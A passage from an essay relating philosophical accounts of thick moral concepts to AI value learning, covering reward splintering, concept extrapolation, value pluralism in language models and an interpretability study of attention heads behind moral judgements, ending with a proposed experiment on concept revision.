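The label rule resembles Stevenson's story about "culture", in which the praise stays with the word. The rule's result depends on what the designers call things, so the rule doesn't correspond to any view of how a thick concept combines evaluation with description. If they had called neglect "poor husbandry", the rule would not have counted it, even though the dogs would have suffered just as long.

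The instances rule is close to Hare's analysis if "attack" is the description that the twenty cases share and −10 is the evaluation attached to it. But the cases share other descriptions, such as "harm that an owner could have prevented", which also covers neglect. Even if Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right that the acts we call cruel must share a pattern, a set of examples may fit several patterns.

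The reason rule is closer to Elstein and Hurka's analyses, which leave some properties unspecified so that a concept can extend to new cases as people decide what is good or bad. But the comparison soon fails, because the designers have stated their reason as a number of days, which is itself a description that an outsider could apply without caring about animals. The rule also requires "suffering" to mean the same thing in both models. If a later model divided suffering into pain and distress, the designers would have to make the same choice again.

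De Blanc's mapping would be a fourth rule. Suppose neglected animals in the new model recover slowly, as sick ones did in the old model. The mapping might then match neglect to "cruelty" with a probability of 0.7 and to "illness", which has a value of −2, with a probability of 0.3. Neglect would have a value of 0.7 × −10 + 0.3 × −2 = −7.6, making it about three-quarters as bad as an attack. This value reflects only how closely neglect behaves like the two older categories, not anyone's judgement of how bad neglect is.

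### Model splintering

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong calls a related problem "model splintering". *Reward splintering for AI design* explains it with the idea that most descriptive labels, such as "happiness" or "human being", stand for a collection of features that usually occur together, not for anything fundamental. When the features stop occurring together, the label applies less well. If the label is also part of what an agent is trying to bring about or avoid, the agent's reward splinters too.

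In the four-cell model of the corridor, the right end is also the cell three steps from the left end, so an agent with either goal would stand in the same place. In the five-cell model, these are different cells. Similarly, in a village where people beat their dogs but always feed them, every cruel act is an attack and also makes a helpless creature suffer. Neglect causes such suffering without being an attack.

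De Blanc's program looks for the best mapping and uses it. An agent that watched for splintering could instead notice that several rules agree about all the old cases but disagree about a new one. This would give it a reason to be cautious, but caution can favor one rule over another. A cautious agent might choose the plan whose lowest score is highest. In the illustration this is plan A, which never scores below 40, while plan B can score 30 and plan C can score 0. The agent would then do nothing for the neglected animals, because one of the rules gives their suffering no weight.

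An AI could also ask people. *Reward splintering for AI design* points out that people deal with splintering in various ways, and suggests that designers may be able to program an AI to do something similar. The AI would use human feedback where it needed to, and extend its goals by itself where people could no longer give useful feedback. Later work calls this kind of task "concept extrapolation".

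This is a sensible way to avoid writing down a complete description of cruelty, but it still relies on people who understand cruelty to answer the agent's questions. The agent is in the position of McDowell's outsider, except that it can ask members of the community about new cases. How well it could apply the concept to new cases without their help depends partly on whether Shapelessness is true.

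It is also debatable whether "happiness" is only a descriptive label. Suppose a drug leaves people smiling and contented but unable to recognise their friends. Some would say these people are happy but their happiness is worthless. Others would deny that these people are happy, perhaps because they see nothing good in the condition. For the second group, an evaluation helps to decide which features matter to the label, so the designers could not first settle what the label covers and then add a value to it.

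### Queloz on filling gaps by inference

Language models learn to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, rather than starting with a list of states and values. Further training adjusts their answers, often using people's ratings. The text contains few verdicts on cases that nobody has discussed, but a model might be able to work these out from the verdicts it does contain. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that true statements are all connected in a relatively simple web that lies don't fit into. Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, doubts that this works for values.

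He accepts that it could work in principle for a subject such as geography. In an example he borrows from Nicholas Rescher, a noughts-and-crosses grid contains a single x. If we know that the x isn't in the top or bottom row, or in the right-hand cell of the middle row, we can infer that it isn't in the right-hand column. Facts of this kind overlap, so a model that has missed one may be able to recover it from the others.

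Value pluralists such as Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams hold that there are many distinct values, that we can't fully realise all of them together, and that no common scale or fixed ranking settles every conflict between them. If someone believes that Paris is both west and east of Prague, one of the beliefs must be false. But if honesty favours telling a friend the truth and kindness counts against it, neither consideration has to be mistaken, and a person who acts on one may reasonably regret what she gave up. Queloz concludes that it will be harder for a language model to fill gaps in its knowledge of values than in its knowledge of facts. Developers who filter inconsistent values out of the training data may even distort what they want the model to learn.

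Sorensen and colleagues built a model called Kaleido that represents such conflicts openly. Given a situation, such as lying to protect a friend's feelings, it generates a hundred possible considerations and removes those that are irrelevant or repetitive. It then scores how relevant each remaining consideration is and whether that consideration supports or opposes the act. Queloz thinks this can usefully remind people of things they had overlooked. But Kaleido learned from text that GPT-4 produced, so its scores show which considerations GPT-4 was likely to mention. Even if a model perfectly predicted what its user would find relevant, she would still have to decide what matters most in her situation.

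This argument seems to apply more to overall decisions than to single thick concepts. "Honesty favours telling her" and "kindness favours silence" do not contradict each other, so a model could learn both and draw further conclusions from each. A model might also learn a lot about which acts are cruel without knowing when something else outweighs cruelty. The argument applies more strongly to concepts that require weighing one thing against another, as courage does on Elstein and Hurka's formula.

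Some philosophers have proposed fitting a model to its user's values. A model fitted to the verdicts of the parents in the dog story would presumably classify neglect as not cruel. That would accurately describe the parents' concept, but it wouldn't help their children decide whether to revise it. Muriel Leuenberger goes further and argues, as Queloz reports in *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors*, that the personal nature of practical deliberation, which he had stressed, counts against personalised moral advisors.

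A language model can also give a word a more definite description without being asked. In an example from *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026), a manager asks a model which applicant is the most qualified. "Qualified" could refer to productivity or how well someone fits into a team, among other things, but the model may pick one reading and answer as if it were the only one. The paper compares this with what Bell calls descriptive masquerade, in which a thick concept passes for a purely descriptive one. For instance, people treat "obesity" as a neutral term although it often implies a judgement about someone's discipline or worth.

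The manager's case resembles a persuasive definition that nobody intended. The manager already approves of qualified applicants, and the model supplies the description to which that approval applies. Stevenson's neighbours could hear the new definition of "culture" and argue with it, but the manager may see only a name at the top of a list.

### What moves a moral verdict inside a model

Researchers can also look inside a language model to see which parts of it produce an evaluation. Earlier work had found components that change a model's answer to a moral prompt. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) asked whether such components respond to moral content, to judgements based on any norm, or only to the word "morally". They studied 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, consisting of seven models from the Llama, Gemma and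 Qwen families, each in a base version and a version trained further to follow instructions.

They concentrated on attention heads, the parts of a model that bring information from earlier words to later ones. The researchers ran a model on the phrase "Mocking a crying child at the playground is morally", but replaced the output of one head with its output for "Comforting a crying child at the playground is morally". They then measured how far the model's prediction for the next word moved towards words such as "acceptable" and away from words such as "wrong".

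In each model they had already picked the ten heads that stood out most on moral phrases when they compared these with neutral ones. To find out what the heads respond to, they wrote new pairs of phrases, and five annotators who did not know the purpose of the study rated 242 of them. The researchers kept the 227 pairs on which the annotators sufficiently agreed with the intended category:

- 80 moral pairs, such as the one about the crying child;
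- 107 pairs about other norms, namely prudence, etiquette, taste and the use of evidence, such as greeting or avoiding the host at a party;
- 40 descriptive pairs about how good a thing or situation is, such as a harvest, in which nobody's conduct is at issue.

The annotators' moral ratings, on a scale from 0 to 3, averaged 2.8 for the moral pairs and 0.2 for the pairs about other norms. The models received each pair both with and without "morally" at the end.

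The researchers also had to control for the fact that, in the basic models, almost every head had a larger effect on the original moral phrases than on the neutral ones. A simple comparison would have made nearly all of them look moral. So for each pair, the researchers divided the effect of the ten heads by the total effect of all heads. A ratio of 1 in the table means that this share was the same for both kinds of phrase.

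| Kinds of phrase compared | With "morally" | Without "morally" |
|---|---|---|
| Moral and other norms | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Moral and descriptive, about a thing | 1.19 | 1.09 |
| Other norms and descriptive, about a thing | 1.19 | 1.21 |
| Other norms and descriptive, about a person | 1.11 | 1.00 |

The ten heads contributed about the same share to moral judgements as to judgements about manners or prudence. The 97.5 per cent confidence interval was 0.92 to 1.07 with the word "morally" and 0.84 to 0.96 without it, leaving little room for a specifically moral component among these heads. Without the word, their share was still four to five times that of ten heads chosen at random, so they weren't simply responding to "morally".

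The comparison with descriptive phrases about a person makes the result more surprising. It uses 58 more pairs in which something good or bad happens to someone, such as winning or losing a raffle. Three language models checked these pairs instead of people, so the evidence is weaker. Without "morally", the heads carried as much of the effect for losing a raffle as for breaking a norm. The heads seem to respond to what is good or bad in connection with people, whether or not anyone has done anything wrong.

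The models also depended on these heads. When the researchers replaced the heads' output with its average, the models' preference for the better version of a moral pair fell by 23 per cent with "morally" and 18 per cent without it, and slightly more for the other norms. On 400 scenarios by other researchers, the same change removed 37 to 39 per cent of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for random heads. The result was less consistent when the models chose between options labelled A and B, with no evaluative words in the prompt or the answer. For moral pairs in this test, removing the ten heads did more damage than removing any random set in only 6 of the 14 models.

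### Words that look like moral content

Liga and colleagues also tested a method that approximates a model's internal state as a sum of a few learned "features". An earlier search had found features that seemed to separate moral from neutral prompts, but most of them turned out to detect the word "morally". When a phrase about a harvest ended in "is morally", they responded almost as strongly as they did to a moral phrase, and they barely responded when a moral phrase ended without the word.

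Studies that compare moral text only with neutral text need to be read with caution, because a classifier could tell the two apart by recognising typical vocabulary. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports Reblitz-Richardson's finding that a simple classifier could recognise moral content in the earliest layer of a model called OLMo-2. The classifier's accuracy stopped improving early in the model's training, but tests that added random noise to the model's internal states showed that the moral information was still developing. The 2026 paper tries to go beyond the contrast between moral and neutral text by looking for separate representations of different moral frameworks.

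The models in the study by Liga and colleagues could identify which kind of norm was at stake. When a prompt ended in "is a matter of", they gave the highest probability to the standard the annotators had chosen for 81 to 92 per cent of the phrases, compared with 20 per cent by chance. In eight of the smaller models, the researchers altered the part of the internal state that corresponds to moral words. In seven, this weakened moral judgements by 2 to 11 per cent and affected other judgements less or not at all. The researchers also calculated the average difference between good and bad versions of the pairs about other norms. By contrast, adding this difference to a model's internal state made moral, non-moral and descriptive judgements more favourable in all 14 models.

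The study doesn't establish Separability, even though one part of the model seems to represent the kind of norm and another good and bad. It compares different norms, not the evaluation and description in a single thick concept. "Mocking" differs from "comforting" in both description and evaluation, so changing one to the other can't show whether a head responds to the description or the evaluation. The separation within the model is also incomplete. A classifier given only the output of the ten heads could identify the kind of norm 83 per cent of the time, the same rate as one given the output of random heads.

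Finding that one mechanism handles everything bad would not settle whether "brutal" has separate descriptive and evaluative parts. Harcourt and Thomas could accept the finding and still deny that the concept has such parts. Similarly, if we found that the same cells in the eye respond to every colour, we would not conclude that "coloured" is a component of "red".

### A test of revision

The study by Liga and colleagues also leaves each category's description unchanged, measuring only how each model judges a fixed set of phrases. Even if researchers could perfectly separate the evaluation in "cruel" from its description inside a model, the evaluation might still change when the model learned a new description. To test this, they would have to revise a concept and then measure the evaluation again.

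It would be better to start with an invented word for something harmless than with "cruel", because ordinary training text contains many condemnations of neglect. Suppose researchers train a model on stories about a village where people call leaving a gate open at night "sarking" and condemn it because it lets goats into the gardens. In later stories the villagers extend the word to leaving a lamp lit, but nobody praises or blames anyone for doing so. The researchers then ask the model to judge a man who left his lamp lit. The table shows what it should answer if its evaluation follows the label, the old instances or the reason.

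| What the evaluation follows | Lamp, without the word | Lamp, with the word "sarking" | Lamp, without the word, in a story where light attracts goats |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label | Not bad | Bad | Not bad |
| The old instances | Not bad | Not bad | Not bad |
| The reason | Not bad | Not bad | Bad |

The researchers would also need to check that the model still condemns open gates. If it doesn't, the later stories might just have weakened what it learned from the earlier ones. The researchers could train another model on later stories that mention lamps but never call anything sarking, to measure how much the extra training changes by itself. If the first model condemned the lit lamp, they could copy the output of individual heads between prompts, as Liga and colleagues did, to see whether its verdicts on gates and lamps depend on the same heads.

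If a model condemned lamps for the sake of the gardens, it would be extending an evaluation for a reason. It might still be unable to do this with "cruel". "Sarking" has a complete description from the start, and the stories then add blame to it, so the experiment assumes that description and evaluation can be separated, which defenders of Inseparability deny.
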